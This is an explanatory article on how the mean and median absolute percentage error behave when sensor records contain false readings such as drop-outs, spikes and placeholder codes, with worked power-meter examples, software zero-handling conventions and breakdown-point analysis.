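# Median and mean absolute percentage error when sensor data contain outliers

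## Percentage errors and faulty sensors

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) both summarize how far a set of forecasts missed. Each miss is expressed as a percentage of the recorded value. The MAPE is the average of these percentages, and the MdAPE is their middle value. The two can be close until a few of the percentages become enormous. Sensor data easily produce such percentages because forecasts are compared with the sensor's records, some of which are wrong. For example, a meter may log zero when it loses its connection, or a database may write −9999 where it has no measurement. One remedy is to report the median instead of the mean, but whether this helps depends on what caused the large percentages and what the evaluator wants to know about the forecast.

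### Scoring against held-out readings

To test a forecaster, usually a statistical model or a neural network, an evaluator splits a sensor's history in two. The forecaster learns from the earlier part only, then forecasts the later part. The evaluator compares each forecast with the value the sensor recorded, called the *actual*. Despite its name, the actual can differ from the true value, because sensors can err. In most cases, the evaluator has only the actual to compare forecasts with.

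*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes two ways to test forecasts. With a fixed origin, all forecasts start from one last known data point. With a rolling origin, the starting point moves forward through the series and each forecast extends the same distance ahead. If the origin moves one hour at a time and every forecast covers the next 24 hours, each hour's record is compared with 24 different forecasts, so one wrong record produces 24 wrong errors. The wrong record also becomes part of the history from which later forecasts start.

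Errors in physical units are hard to compare between sensors. An error of 5 kW is negligible for a substation that carries 5,000 kW but very large for a household that draws 2 kW. Percentages have no unit, so forecasters often use them to compare performance between data sets, according to the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy*. They are also easy to explain to someone who has to act on the forecast. NX-AI's *Forecast Evaluation*, the documentation of a commercial forecasting model, explains that a MAPE of 10% means the forecast is off by 10% of the actual value on average. However, Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a MAPE of 1% could be excellent or poor for a given series, and that only a comparison with a simple benchmark forecast can show which.

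### APE, MAPE and MdAPE

Write $y_t$ for the actual at time $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ for the forecast of it. The absolute percentage error (APE) is the size of the miss divided by the size of the actual:

$$\text{APE}_t = 100 \times \frac{|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{|y_t|}$$

With $n$ scored readings, the two summaries are

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \text{APE}_t \qquad\qquad \text{MdAPE} = \text{median}(\text{APE}_1, \dots, \text{APE}_n)$$

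The MdAPE is the middle value when the APEs are sorted from smallest to largest. If $n$ is even, there are two middle values, and the usual convention is to average them, as *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) does. Half of the APEs are at or below the MdAPE. If an actual is exactly zero, its APE is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

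Five readings from a power meter show the arithmetic.

| Reading | Actual (kW) | Forecast (kW) | Miss (kW) | APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 2 | 50 | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| 3 | 80 | 88 | 8 | 10% |
| 4 | 20 | 23 | 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 100 | 98 | 2 | 2% |

The MAPE is (5 + 6 + 10 + 15 + 2) / 5 = 7.6%. In order, the APEs are 2, 5, 6, 10 and 15, so the MdAPE is 6%. The error is 3 kW at both readings 2 and 4, but the APE is two and a half times as large at reading 4 because the actual value is smaller. The MAPE is also higher than the MdAPE, although nothing is wrong with the meter. A few larger APEs can raise the mean, so a gap between the two does not by itself prove that a sensor has failed.

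The MAPE is more established than the MdAPE. It was the primary measure in the M-competition, a 1982 contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 time series, and most textbooks recommend it, as Hyndman and Koehler (2006) note in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. The MdAPE comes from the same tradition of the 1980s and 1990s, when researchers ranked forecasting methods over large collections of mostly economic series and worried that one odd series could decide the ranking. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) and Fildes (1992) both recommended the MdAPE, among other measures. They took the median across series, using one APE from each series at a given distance ahead. People who score a sensor usually take the median across the hours of a single meter, so a recommendation for comparing methods across many series does not automatically apply to them.

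### The need for a meaningful zero

Dividing the error by the actual value makes sense only when zero means "none", as it does for power in kilowatts or flow in litres per second. Zero degrees Celsius is just the freezing point of water, so the APE of a temperature forecast depends on the scale used. If the forecast is 11 °C and the actual temperature is 10 °C, the APE is 10%. For the same forecast, the APE is 3.6% in Fahrenheit (51.8 against 50) and about 0.35% in kelvins, a scale that does start from a true zero.

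The MdAPE of a Celsius forecast is as arbitrary as its MAPE, since every APE depends on where the scale puts its zero. For temperature, it is sensible to report the error in degrees instead. Quantities that swing between positive and negative cause similar trouble because they keep passing through zero. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize machine-learning papers that apply the MAPE to series with values between −1 and 1, apparently in the belief that it is a general-purpose error measure for time series.

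### How sensor records go wrong

*Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home devices, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running but reporting incorrect data. Transmission, storage or later processing can also corrupt a reading. For scoring forecasts, it is enough to know which pattern appears in the record, and five patterns matter most.

In a *drop-out*, the record falls to zero or close to it while the real quantity does not. This can happen even when the hardware works. *ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014* (Trindade, 2015) contains the electricity consumption of 370 Portuguese clients in 15-minute steps over four years. Every March, on the day the clocks go forward, the values between 1:00 and 2:00 am are zero for every client, because the software needed 96 values per day and filled the skipped hour with zeros. This affects 16 of the 140,256 values per client,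 or roughly one in 9,000. Clients who joined after 2011 also have zeros for the entire period before they joined, which can be a far larger share. According to its description, the data set has no missing values, which is true in the sense that every cell contains a number.

A *spike* is a sudden jump that lasts for one reading or a few. The same Portuguese data contain mild spikes in October, when the clocks go back, because the values between 1:00 and 2:00 am combine two hours of consumption and are about twice what they should be. *Sensor Faults*, by Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, looks for errors in four real deployments of wireless sensors and shows a humidity sensor with one sample at roughly three times the level of the samples around it. Short circuits can cause such readings, and so can software errors in communication and logging.

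A *stuck value* repeats while the world moves. One sensor that Sharma and colleagues examined measured chlorophyll in a lake until a fault in the board that turns its voltage into a number made it report four to five times the real concentration. That is easy to see on a plot. A sensor that freezes at an ordinary level is harder to notice, and data processing can produce the same pattern on purpose. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, filled short gaps in their source data by repeating the last valid reading. Filled values make up 1.34% of the values to be forecast in the test windows of their Beijing air-pollution series and 0.22% in those of a wind turbine's power. (The artificial faults that their benchmark adds go into the forecaster's inputs and never into the actuals.)

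*Drift* is a slow change in a sensor's calibration that moves its readings away from the true values, perhaps by a few percent over a year. A drifting thermometer still shows warm afternoons and cold nights, so its record looks normal. Sharma and colleagues call detecting calibration errors an open problem when neither the true values nor a model of the sensor's expected behavior is available. Unlike the other faults, which put large errors into a few actuals, drift puts small errors into many.

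A *placeholder code* is an impossible number that stands for "no valid measurement". AmeriFlux, a network of stations that measure the exchange of carbon dioxide and water between land and air, prescribes −9999. The UC Irvine ML Repository's *Air Quality* (2016) data, from road-level sensors in an Italian city, use −200. Such a code does no harm as long as everyone who uses the data knows about it. But the repository's table of variables marks the gas concentrations as having no missing values, so a program that relies on the table will treat −200 milligrams of carbon monoxide per cubic metre as an actual value.

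Sensor faults are much more common in some data sets than in others. Sharma and colleagues found faults in fewer than 0.01% of samples in a six-month data set and in close to 20% in a three-month one. They counted spikes, constant readings and bursts of noise but not calibration errors, so the true shares may be higher. The percentages are also estimates, because the statistical methods they used to detect faults miss some and flag some good readings as faulty. With a range this wide, nobody should assume a fault rate for a new sensor without checking its data.

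### False readings and genuine extremes

An unusual sensor reading is not necessarily a fault. Zhang, Meratnia and Havinga (2010), in *Outlier Detection Techniques for Wireless Sensor Networks*, list three sources of outliers, which are noise and errors, real events, and malicious attacks on the network. The field's terminology does not distinguish these very clearly. *Tureis* classifies a spike as a type of fault, while *A systematic data characteristic understanding framework towards physical-sensor big data challenges* (2025) treats abnormal spikes as signs of important events that the sensors detected. Both usages are reasonable, because a fault and a real event can look the same on a plot and differ only in what happened at the site. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that, without the true values, "fault" strictly means only a deviation from what one expected.

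But the difference is decisive when judging a forecast. Suppose the forecast for some hour is 50 kW and the meter records 200 kW. If the logger garbled the number, this is a *false reading*, an actual that is wrong because the sensor, its connection or the data processing failed. The resulting APE of 75% measures the distance between the forecast and a mistake, so it is no evidence of how well the forecaster did. If instead a factory switched on its furnaces and really drew 200 kW, the record is a *genuine extreme*. The forecaster missed it, and this may be the hour the grid operator cared about most. The APE is 75% in both cases, so an evaluator can't distinguish them using any summary computed from APEs alone.

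True values near zero also cause problems for percentage errors, and people often confuse them with drop-outs. A solar panel delivers nothing at night, and a closed valve lets nothing through. Hyndman and Koehler give an example from sales, a lubricant sold in large containers, which has no sales in some months, and they stress that such series are not unusual. The record is correct and any miss is real, but the percentage error divides an ordinary miss by a tiny number or by zero. An evaluator who sees a zero in the record therefore has to find out whether the quantity was really zero or the measurement failed, because the remedies differ.

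### A hundred hours at 50 kW

An example with a hypothetical meter isolates the effect of false readings. The true load is 50 kW in each of 100 hours. The forecast is too high by a different percentage each hour: 0.2%, 0.4%, and so on up to 20%. The forecasts therefore range from 50.1 to 60 kW.

While the meter works, every actual value is 50 kW and the APEs are these 100 percentages. They are evenly spaced, so their mean lies halfway between the smallest and the largest: (0.2 + 20) / 2 = 10.1%. The two middle values are 10.0% and 10.2%, so the MdAPE is also 10.1%. The mean absolute error, the average miss in physical units, is 5.05 kW. Real errors are rarely spread so evenly, but the even spacing makes the mean and the median agree at the outset, so any later difference between them is due to the meter.

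The meter will misread five of the hours, those with forecasts of 51, 53, 55, 57 and 59 kW. Five in a hundred is well inside the range that Sharma and colleagues found in the field. The true APEs in these hours are 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18%, which average 10%, so these hours are about as hard to forecast as the rest. The misreadings don't change the forecasts or the actual load, which is still 50 kW. The forecaster is therefore still off by 10.1% on average, and a trustworthy summary of its quality should be near that number.

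## How near-zero and false readings distort the mean

The effect of the five misread hours on the MAPE depends almost entirely on the number the meter logs in place of 50 kW. If it logs 0.5 kW, the MAPE rises from 10.1% to about 555%. If it logs 5,000 kW, a mistake a hundred times as large in kilowatts, the MAPE rises only to about 14.5%. The results differ because the APE divides by the actual value, which here is the logged reading.

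### The two ends of the ratio

For a forecast $f$ and an actual $y$, both positive, the APE simplifies to

$$\text{APE} = 100 \times \left|\frac{f}{y} - 1\right|$$

so it depends only on the ratio of forecast to actual. If the actual is below the forecast, $f/y$ is greater than 1 and has no upper limit. If the actual is above the forecast, $f/y$ lies between 0 and 1, and the APE cannot reach 100%. A forecast of 50 kW gives these values:

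| Recorded actual (kW) | Miss (kW) | APE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49.95 | 99,900% |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 9,900% |
| 5 | 45 | 900% |
| 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 99% |

For a forecast of 50 kW, each tenfold drop in a near-zero actual value multiplies the APE by roughly ten, although the error in kilowatts hardly changes. Raising the actual value from 500 to 5,000 kW makes the error eleven times as large but adds only nine percentage points to the APE. The APE is 100% when the actual value is half the forecast, so a false reading of 25 kW adds slightly more to the mean than one of 5,000 kW or even five million.

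When the actual value $y$ is negative and the forecast $f$ is positive, the absolute error is $f + |y|$. The APE is therefore $100 \times (1 + f/|y|)$, which is always above 100%, but only slightly so for a large negative reading such as −9999.

### Five misread hours

In the example, the 95 correctly recorded hours have APEs that add up to 960 percentage points, which contributes 9.6 points to the average over 100 hours. The rest comes from the five faulty hours, whose forecasts are 51, 53, 55, 57 and 59 kW. If the meter records 0.5 kW in each of them, their APEs are 10,100, 10,500, 10,900, 11,300 and 11,700%. These add up to 54,500, so the MAPE is (960 + 54,500) / 100 = 554.6%. The same calculation for other false readings gives:

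| The five hours recorded as | APEs in these hours | MAPE | Share of the total from these hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kW (correct) | 2 to 18% | 10.1% | 5% |
| 100 kW | 41 to 49% | 11.9% | 19% |
| 5,000 kW | about 99% | 14.5% | 34% |
| −9999 | about 101% | 14.6% | 34% |
| 5 kW | 920 to 1,080% | 59.6% | 84% |
| 0.5 kW | 10,100 to 11,700% | 554.6% | 98% |
| 0 kW | infinite | infinite | not defined |

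The five forecasts sum to 275 kW, and this makes it possible to write the MAPE as a function of the false reading $y$:

$$\text{MAPE} = \begin{cases} 4.6 + 275/y & \text{if } 0 < y \le 51 \\ 14.6 - 275/y & \text{if } y \ge 59 \\ 14.6 + 275/|y| & \text{if } y < 0 \end{cases}$$

(in percent, with $y$ in kW). False high readings therefore cannot raise the MAPE above 14.6% here. More generally, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the actuals are false and too high, the MAPE is below $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the MAPE of the good hours plus $\varepsilon \times 100\%$, so if 5% of the readings are falsely high, they add at most five percentage points. False low readings have no such limit, and the MAPE exceeds 14.6% once they fall below 27.5 kW.

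Drop-out readings are often near zero rather than exactly zero, because a disconnected sensor may still report a little electrical noise. The level of this noise then determines the MAPE. With the same forecasts and real load, the MAPE is 59.6% when the noise is 5 kW, 554.6% at 0.5 kW, and about 5,505% at 0.05 kW. A single bad value can distort the mean even over a long test period. If one reading in 10,000 hours is 5 watts and the forecast is 50 kW, its APE is about a million percent, which adds about 100 percentage points to the MAPE.

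Low false readings distort the MAPE more, but they are also easier to notice. Hardly anyone would publish a MAPE of 555% without checking the data, whereas 14.5% is believable for a mediocre forecaster, even though it overstates the true average error by 44%. Placeholder codes can go unnoticed because they can also produce a believable MAPE. The code −9999 has a limited effect on the MAPE only because it is so far from zero. In this example, the Italian air-quality code, −200, would give 16.0%, and −1 would give about 290%.

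### Exact zeros in software

If a target value is exactly zero, the mean has no finite value, so each program needs a convention for handling it. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) constructed ten target values and predictions that were each exactly 1 too high. The APE is 0.5% where the target is 200 and 200% where it is 0.5. One target is zero, which makes its APE infinite. When they excluded that target, the MAPE was 43.2%. The Python library scikit-learn, which replaces the zero in the denominator with about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, returned 4.5 × 10¹⁴ as a ratio, or 4.5 × 10¹⁶ percent.

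Other software, such as the forecasting program Crystal Ball, drops the term when the actual value is zero, according to Oracle's documentation page *MAPE*. With five exact zeros in the 100-hour example, scikit-learn's convention gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ percent. Dropping the five terms gives 10.1% if the divisor is 95 and 9.6% if it stays at 100. These lower figures are close to the truth here because the five hours were about as hard to forecast as the others, but an evaluator can't assume that in general. Someone who compares a published MAPE with their own therefore needs to know which convention each program used. The same problem would arise in the Portuguese electricity data for any test period that includes the March clock change, unless the forecast for the skipped hour is also zero.

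### False readings that reach the forecaster

The unequal effect of low and high readings depends on the five misreadings not changing the forecasts. It can disappear in a rolling-origin test if false readings in the history strongly affect later forecasts. The extreme case is the naive forecast, which repeats the last recorded value. Hewamalage and colleagues consider it an essential benchmark for series that wander without a fixed level, such as wind power.

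Suppose the load is a steady 50 kW and the meter logs a single spike of 5,000 kW. The naive forecast for that hour is 50 kW, so its APE is 99%. For the next hour the naive forecast is 5,000 kW, the meter correctly records 50 kW, and the APE is 9,900%. A drop-out to 0.5 kW produces the same two errors in the opposite order, so a reading a hundred times too low raises the naive forecast's mean APE by the same amount as one a hundred times too high.

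In a test of 100 hours, one such spike adds about 100 percentage points to the benchmark's MAPE. A smoother model, which reacts less to its latest input, will have a far lower MAPE than the benchmark even if it forecasts the real load no better. An evaluator who finds a very large MAPE should therefore check the hour after a spike as well as the lowest readings.

### Why more data need not help

A longer test period does not reduce the effect of bad readings on the mean if faults keep occurring at the same rate. A thousand hours with fifty drop-outs to 0.5 kW give the same 555% mean error as a hundred hours with five. More data make the mean more stable but do not correct the distortion.

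If readings can fall arbitrarily close to zero, the average may not settle at all. Suppose the forecast is a fixed $f > 0$, and the probability density of the actuals is at least some $c > 0$ everywhere between zero and a small level $\delta$, with $\delta \le f/2$. In plain terms, the chance that a reading falls below a tiny value $y$ is at least $c \times y$. In this range $f/y - 1$ is at least $f/(2y)$, so the expected APE, written as a ratio, satisfies

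$$\mathbb{E}[\text{APE}] \;\ge\; \int_0^{\delta} \frac{f}{2y}\, c \, dy \;=\; \frac{cf}{2}\Big[\ln y\Big]_0^{\delta} \;=\; \infty$$

because $\ln y$ falls without limit as $y$ approaches zero. The readings near zero become rarer in proportion to $y$, but their APEs grow in proportion to $1/y$, and the two effects cancel at every scale.

*Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) includes an example with a quantity spread evenly between −1 and 1. The expected APE is infinite for every constant forecast except zero, whose APE is always 100%. The paper also gives a general condition for the expected APE to be finite whatever the forecast: the actual value must have no chance of being exactly zero, and values near zero must become rare quickly enough. A load that never falls below 40 kW meets this condition, and the APE of a 50 kW forecast then always stays below 100%.

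The argument assumes that the forecast does not shrink along with the actual. If a forecast is always 10% too high, its APE stays at 10% however close to zero the actual comes. A forecast could behave this way for a solar panel at dusk, where the decline is predictable. But forecasters can't be expected to predict a drop-out, so the assumption is realistic for faulty readings. A small share of faulty readings is enough to make the expected APE infinite. For example, if a meter records noise centred on zero in one hour out of a thousand, its actuals have positive density at zero, even if the true load never falls below 40 kW.

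If actual readings are spread evenly between 0 and 100 kW and the forecast is always 50 kW, about one of $n$ readings will fall below $100/n$ kW. Even excluding readings below that level, the average APE is about 162% for 100 readings, 391% for 10,000 and 621% for a million. A lowest reading of about $100/n$ kW adds about 50 percentage points to the MAPE, regardless of $n$. In about one sample in a hundred, the lowest reading is a hundred times smaller and adds about 5,000 points. Two evaluators with a million readings each from the same meter could therefore report very different scores.

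Real meters store a limited number of decimals, so their readings can't come arbitrarily close to zero without being zero. This makes the expected APE of the non-zero readings finite, but its value depends on the rounding. In the same case, the same forecast has a long-run MAPE, excluding exact zeros, of about 420% if the meter stores steps of 0.01 kW and about 535% if it stores steps of 0.001 kW.

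### How a worse forecaster can win

Besides inflating scores, near-zero readings can reverse the ranking of forecasters. This matters more than equal inflation would, because many evaluations only need to find the best forecaster. In the 100-hour example, the true load is 50 kW, so a flat forecast of 40 kW is 20% too low every hour. Its average error against the true load is about twice the original forecaster's.

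| The five hours recorded as | MAPE, original | MAPE, flat 40 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kW (correct) | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| 5,000 kW | 14.5% | 24.0% |
| −9999 | 14.6% | 24.0% |
| 5 kW | 59.6% | 54.0% |
| 0.5 kW | 554.6% | 414.0% |

The large false readings raise both forecasts' MAPE by similar amounts, so the better forecast stays ahead. The order reverses once the false readings drop below about 8 kW. When the actual value is close to zero, the APE is roughly the forecast divided by the actual, so lower forecasts score better in those five hours. The flat forecast predicts a total of 200 kW for them and the original predicts 275 kW, a difference that outweighs the flat forecast's larger errors in the other 95 hours. MAPE tends to favour low forecasts even on clean data, but the order would not have reversed on clean data here. With exact zeros, both scores are infinite and the forecasts can't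 be ranked. Under scikit-learn's convention, the flat forecast would win again, almost entirely because of those five hours.

False readings can reverse the ranking of two forecasters only if their forecasts differ in the faulty hours. If both predict the same load there, the false readings add the same amount to both scores and the better forecaster stays ahead, though its lead may look negligible. For example, suppose an improved version of the original forecaster halves its errors in the 95 good hours and leaves the other five unchanged. If the faulty hours read 0.5 kW, the MAPE falls only from 554.6% to 549.8%.

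### When the low values are real

A near-zero reading can distort the mean even when it is correct. Suppose a solar installation delivers 4 kW at noon against a forecast of 3.6 kW, and 0.02 kW at dusk against a forecast of 0.1 kW. The APE is 10% at noon and 400% at dusk. The dusk reading contributes forty times as much to the MAPE, although its error in kilowatts is a fifth as large.

Most published demonstrations of the problem concern genuine values of this kind. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler applied four simple methods to three real series. They used the average of all past values, the naive forecast, and two forms of exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight. The series were the lubricant sales, the monthly stock returns of the Walt Disney Corporation, and a series called N0472 from a forecasting competition. The sales and the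 returns both contain exact zeros, and the resulting tables of error measures contain many infinite values. Some other entries are very large because the denominator is close to zero, and some are undefined because the calculation divides zero by zero. The APE can also be undefined in this way, since it is 0/0 when a forecaster correctly predicts no sales for a month.

N0472 causes trouble for a different reason. Some of its consecutive values are equal, so measures that divide by the change from one value to the next end up dividing by zero. The APE divides by the value itself, so repetition alone does not make it infinite. A stuck sensor would also produce repeated values, so an evaluator who switches measures to avoid one kind of division by zero can run into another in the same data.

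Forecasters use the term *intermittent demand* for series like the lubricant sales, which have occasional orders and many periods with none. Hyndman (2006), in *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand*, considers some traditional measures unsuitable for such series because they can be infinite or undefined. In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) compared five classical methods with TimesFM-3, a large neural network that Google Research trained on many time series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. Each method forecast the last 12 values of 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes. In the intermittent process, each period has a 30% chance of a demand and is otherwise zero, so the chance that 12 values in a row contain no zero is 0.3¹², about one in two million. As expected, the MAPE was undefined for all 800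 intermittent series.

The MAPE was therefore missing from the comparison where the choice of measure mattered most. On the intermittent series, TimesFM-3 had a lower mean absolute scaled error (MASE) than the classical methods. MASE divides the average absolute error by the typical absolute error of a naive forecast on earlier data. TimesFM-3 did worse than the best classical method on a measure that used squared errors.

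Ebrahim and colleagues also report that the MAPE reorders the methods on series where it is defined, but their main example does not support this. For a process with a strong yearly pattern, repeating last year's values ranks first by MAPE and TimesFM-3 ranks second. By MASE, AutoARIMA, an automatic statistical method, ranks first whenever the history has at least 48 values. But the MAPE figures apparently pool all four history lengths, including the shortest, 24 values, on which AutoARIMA does badly. Averaging the published MASE figures over the same four lengths gives 1.03 for repeating last year's values, 1.23 for TimesFM-3 and 1.27 for AutoARIMA, and all six methods then rank in the same order as by MAPE.

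When results for the other processes are averaged in the same way, MASE and MAPE give similar rankings. They rank all six methods identically on six of the eight processes with a defined MAPE. On one of the other two, a combination of classical methods swaps third and fourth place with the repetition of last year's values. On the other, a steadily drifting series, TimesFM-3 moves from third place by MASE to first by MAPE, but the top four methods are within 2% of each other by MASE. This agreement is expected from the formula. The researchers chose the processes so that percentage errors would be defined everywhere except on the intermittent series, and most of the processes start from or fluctuate around 100. *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015) describes the MAPE as generally appropriate for such quantities, which are positive by design and stay quite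 far from zero.

Tests on real demand data are less conclusive. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul and a household's electricity consumption. They split each data set into five parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other four, so the models usually learned from both earlier and later data. For the bicycles, the average error was 14.6 rentals and the MAPE was 16.6%. An error of that size is 1.5% of the rentals in an hour with 1,000 and 146% in a quiet hour with 10, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the quiet hours dominate the MAPE.

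That is plausible, but the two averages can't establish it, because they don't show how large the misses were in quiet and busy hours. If the model missed by fewer bicycles when demand was low, as one would expect, the quiet hours would matter less than the calculation with a constant miss suggests. For the household, the average miss was 0.0216 and the MAPE only 3.5%, which gives little sign of distortion. The study also doesn't compare how the MAPE and the average miss rank competing models on these data. A breakdown of the APEs by level of demand would show how much of the 16.6% comes from the quiet hours.

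## How the median limits the damage, and where its protection ends

The MdAPE depends on the order of the APEs and hardly at all on their sizes. The five power-meter readings with APEs of 2, 5, 6, 10 and 15% have an MdAPE of 6%. If the meter had logged 0.2 kW instead of 20 kW at the reading with the 15% error, that APE would be 11,400% and the MAPE about 2,285%, but the MdAPE would still be 6%, because that APE was already the largest of the five.

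A false reading changes the median only if it moves an APE across the middle of the sorted values. If the meter logs 1 kW for the reading whose true APE is 2%, that APE becomes 9,700%. The sorted values are then 5, 6, 10, 15 and 9,700%, and the MdAPE rises from 6% to 10%. It would also be 10% if the false APE were 11% or a million percent.

### The hundred hours again

In the 100-hour example, the true APEs of the five misread hours are 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18%. Drop-outs or large spikes raise all five above 20%. Two were already above the median, so only three cross it, and the median moves up three places in the sorted list. Neighbouring APEs are 0.2 percentage points apart, so the MdAPE rises by 0.6 points, from 10.1% to 10.7%.

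| The five hours recorded as | MAPE | MdAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kW (correct) | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 100 kW | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| 5,000 kW | 14.5% | 10.7% |
| −9999 | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| 5 kW | 59.6% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 kW | 554.6% | 10.7% |
| 0 kW | infinite | 10.7% |
| 55 kW | 9.8% | 9.5% |

In the last row, the false readings happen to lie close to the forecasts. Their APEs, between 0 and 7.3%, fall below the median, so they lower it and make the forecaster look slightly better than it is.

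The median also ranks the two forecasters from the earlier comparison correctly. The flat forecast of 40 kW has an MdAPE of 20% whatever the meter logs in the five hours, so the original forecaster still ranks first even when its MAPE is higher. When those five hours read 0.5 kW, the improved version that halves the errors in the 95 good hours hardly lowers the MAPE, but it cuts the MdAPE by half, from 10.7% to 5.35%.

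### Infinite and undefined percentages

A recorded zero produces an infinite APE, which ranks above every finite one, so the MdAPE stays finite as long as fewer than half of the APEs are infinite. The Python forecasting library sktime returns a large number in place of infinity, according to its documentation page for *median_absolute_percentage_error*. This substitution is harmless for the median because any sufficiently large number has the same rank. Excluding the five zeros from the 100-hour example instead gives an MdAPE of 10.2%.

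The ratio 0/0 is harder to handle because it has no place in the ranking. Suppose a solar plant's recorded and forecast output are both zero in 40 night hours out of 100, and the APEs in the other 60 hours are spread evenly from 0 to 20%. If the evaluator counts the night hours as perfect forecasts, the MdAPE is about 3.3%. Leaving them out gives 10%, and ranking them last, as if their APEs were infinite, gives about 16.7%.

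Software may make this choice without notifying the user. For instance, scikit-learn counts every correctly forecast zero as a perfect score. For a solar plant, leaving out nighttime hours seems most sensible, since forecasting zero output in the dark takes no skill. A published MdAPE is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how zeros were treated.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians describe this kind of resistance with the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of contaminated data that can push a summary to any value. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined the concept mathematically. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, describes it more plainly as the fraction of gross errors needed to make an estimate completely unreliable. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, trace a simpler version for finite lists of numbers to work by Donoho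 and Huber in the early 1980s. In this version, the breakdown point of a summary of $n$ numbers is $k/n$, where $k$ is the smallest number of replacements that can move the summary without limit.

For the mean, $k = 1$, so the breakdown point is $1/n$, which approaches zero as the list grows. For the median it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left\lfloor \frac{n+1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. That is 3 out of 5, 50 out of 100, and one half in the limit. Some texts count the largest number of bad values that a summary survives rather than the smallest number that ruins it, which lowers these figures by $1/n$.

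False readings near zero can raise the MAPE or the MdAPE without limit, but they can't push either below zero, because APEs can't be negative. The breakdown point describes the worst possible faults, and drop-outs are close to the worst for percentage errors.

The MdAPE rises abruptly once half the readings are wrong. If the meter reads 0.5 kW in 49 of the 100 hours, the two middle APEs both come from hours that it recorded correctly, so the MdAPE can't exceed 19.9%. With a fiftieth drop-out, one of the two middle values is a false APE of nearly 10,000% or more, and the MdAPE jumps to about 5,000% or higher.

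Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, point out that a breakdown point is useful only to someone who knows whether the share of errors lies above or below it. In Hampel's 1973 survey, engineering data typically contained about 10% wild values, and one study of seismograph readings identified 5% certain gross errors and another 2% suspected ones. Hampel concluded that 5 to 10% wrong values seemed to be the rule. These figures are old and only partly about sensors, but they are compatible with the shares that Sharma and colleagues found in wireless deployments, and all of them are far below one half.

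So breakdown is rarely the problem for a sensor that works most of the time. It is also a crude standard. In the lectures *Robust statistics*, Loh (2023) calls it a "very rough notion" that has nothing to do with how the data are distributed. With 49 drop-outs the MdAPE has not broken down, yet it may equal the error from one of the forecaster's worst hours. An evaluator with 10 or 20% false readings needs to know how far the median has moved, which the breakdown point does not show.

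### How far the median moves below one half

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of $n$ actuals is false, with $\varepsilon$ below one half, so that $(1-\varepsilon)n$ readings are good. The median is at position $n/2$ in the sorted list of all APEs, and we need to determine which good APE is there.

If every false APE is larger than the middle, as with drop-outs, the first $n/2$ places all belong to good readings. The median is then the good APE with rank $n/2$ out of $(1-\varepsilon)n$. If every false APE is smaller than the middle, the false ones take up the first $\varepsilon n$ places, and the median is the good APE with rank $n/2 - \varepsilon n$. Any mixture of the two falls in between. Dividing the ranks by the number of good readings gives the limits, where $Q(p)$ is the value that a share $p$ of the good APEs do not exceed:

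$$Q\!\left(\frac{0.5-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right) \;\le\; \text{observed MdAPE} \;\le\; Q\!\left(\frac{0.5}{1-\varepsilon}\right)$$

In the 100-hour example, the median lies midway between the 50th and 51st of the 95 good APEs, and 50/95 is 52.6%, which matches the upper limit. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, prove the same result for any distribution. They also show that the limits are tight, meaning that suitable false values can bring the observed median arbitrarily close to either one.

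How much a shift in percentile changes the score depends on how the good APEs are distributed. The table gives two cases, both with a true median of 10%. In one, the APEs are spread evenly from 0 to 20%. In the other, they follow an exponential distribution, where small errors are the most common and one hour in ten has an error above 33%.

| Contamination share ε | Percentiles of the good APEs | MdAPE, even spread | MdAPE, long tail |
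|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.4 to 52.6 | 9.5 to 10.5% | 9.3 to 10.8% |
| 10% | 44.4 to 55.6 | 8.9 to 11.1% | 8.5 to 11.7% |
| 20% | 37.5 to 62.5 | 7.5 to 12.5% | 6.8 to 14.2% |
| 30% | 28.6 to 71.4 | 5.7 to 14.3% | 4.9 to 18.1% |
| 40% | 16.7 to 83.3 | 3.3 to 16.7% | 2.6 to 25.8% |

When 5% of the data are outliers, the distortion is small enough to ignore for most purposes. At 20%, a forecaster with a true median error of 10% can have an MdAPE of 14%, which is wrong but still usable compared with a MAPE in the hundreds. At 40%, the MdAPE is nearly worthless, even though the share of outliers is still below its breakdown point.

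Loh derives the corresponding shift for normally distributed data, which is at most 0.14 standard deviations with 10% contamination and 0.32 with 20%. No other summary that changes by c when c is added to every value has a smaller worst-case shift. The proof assumes a symmetric distribution, but APEs usually pile up near zero with a long tail above, so it does not establish that the MdAPE is the best possible summary of contaminated APEs.

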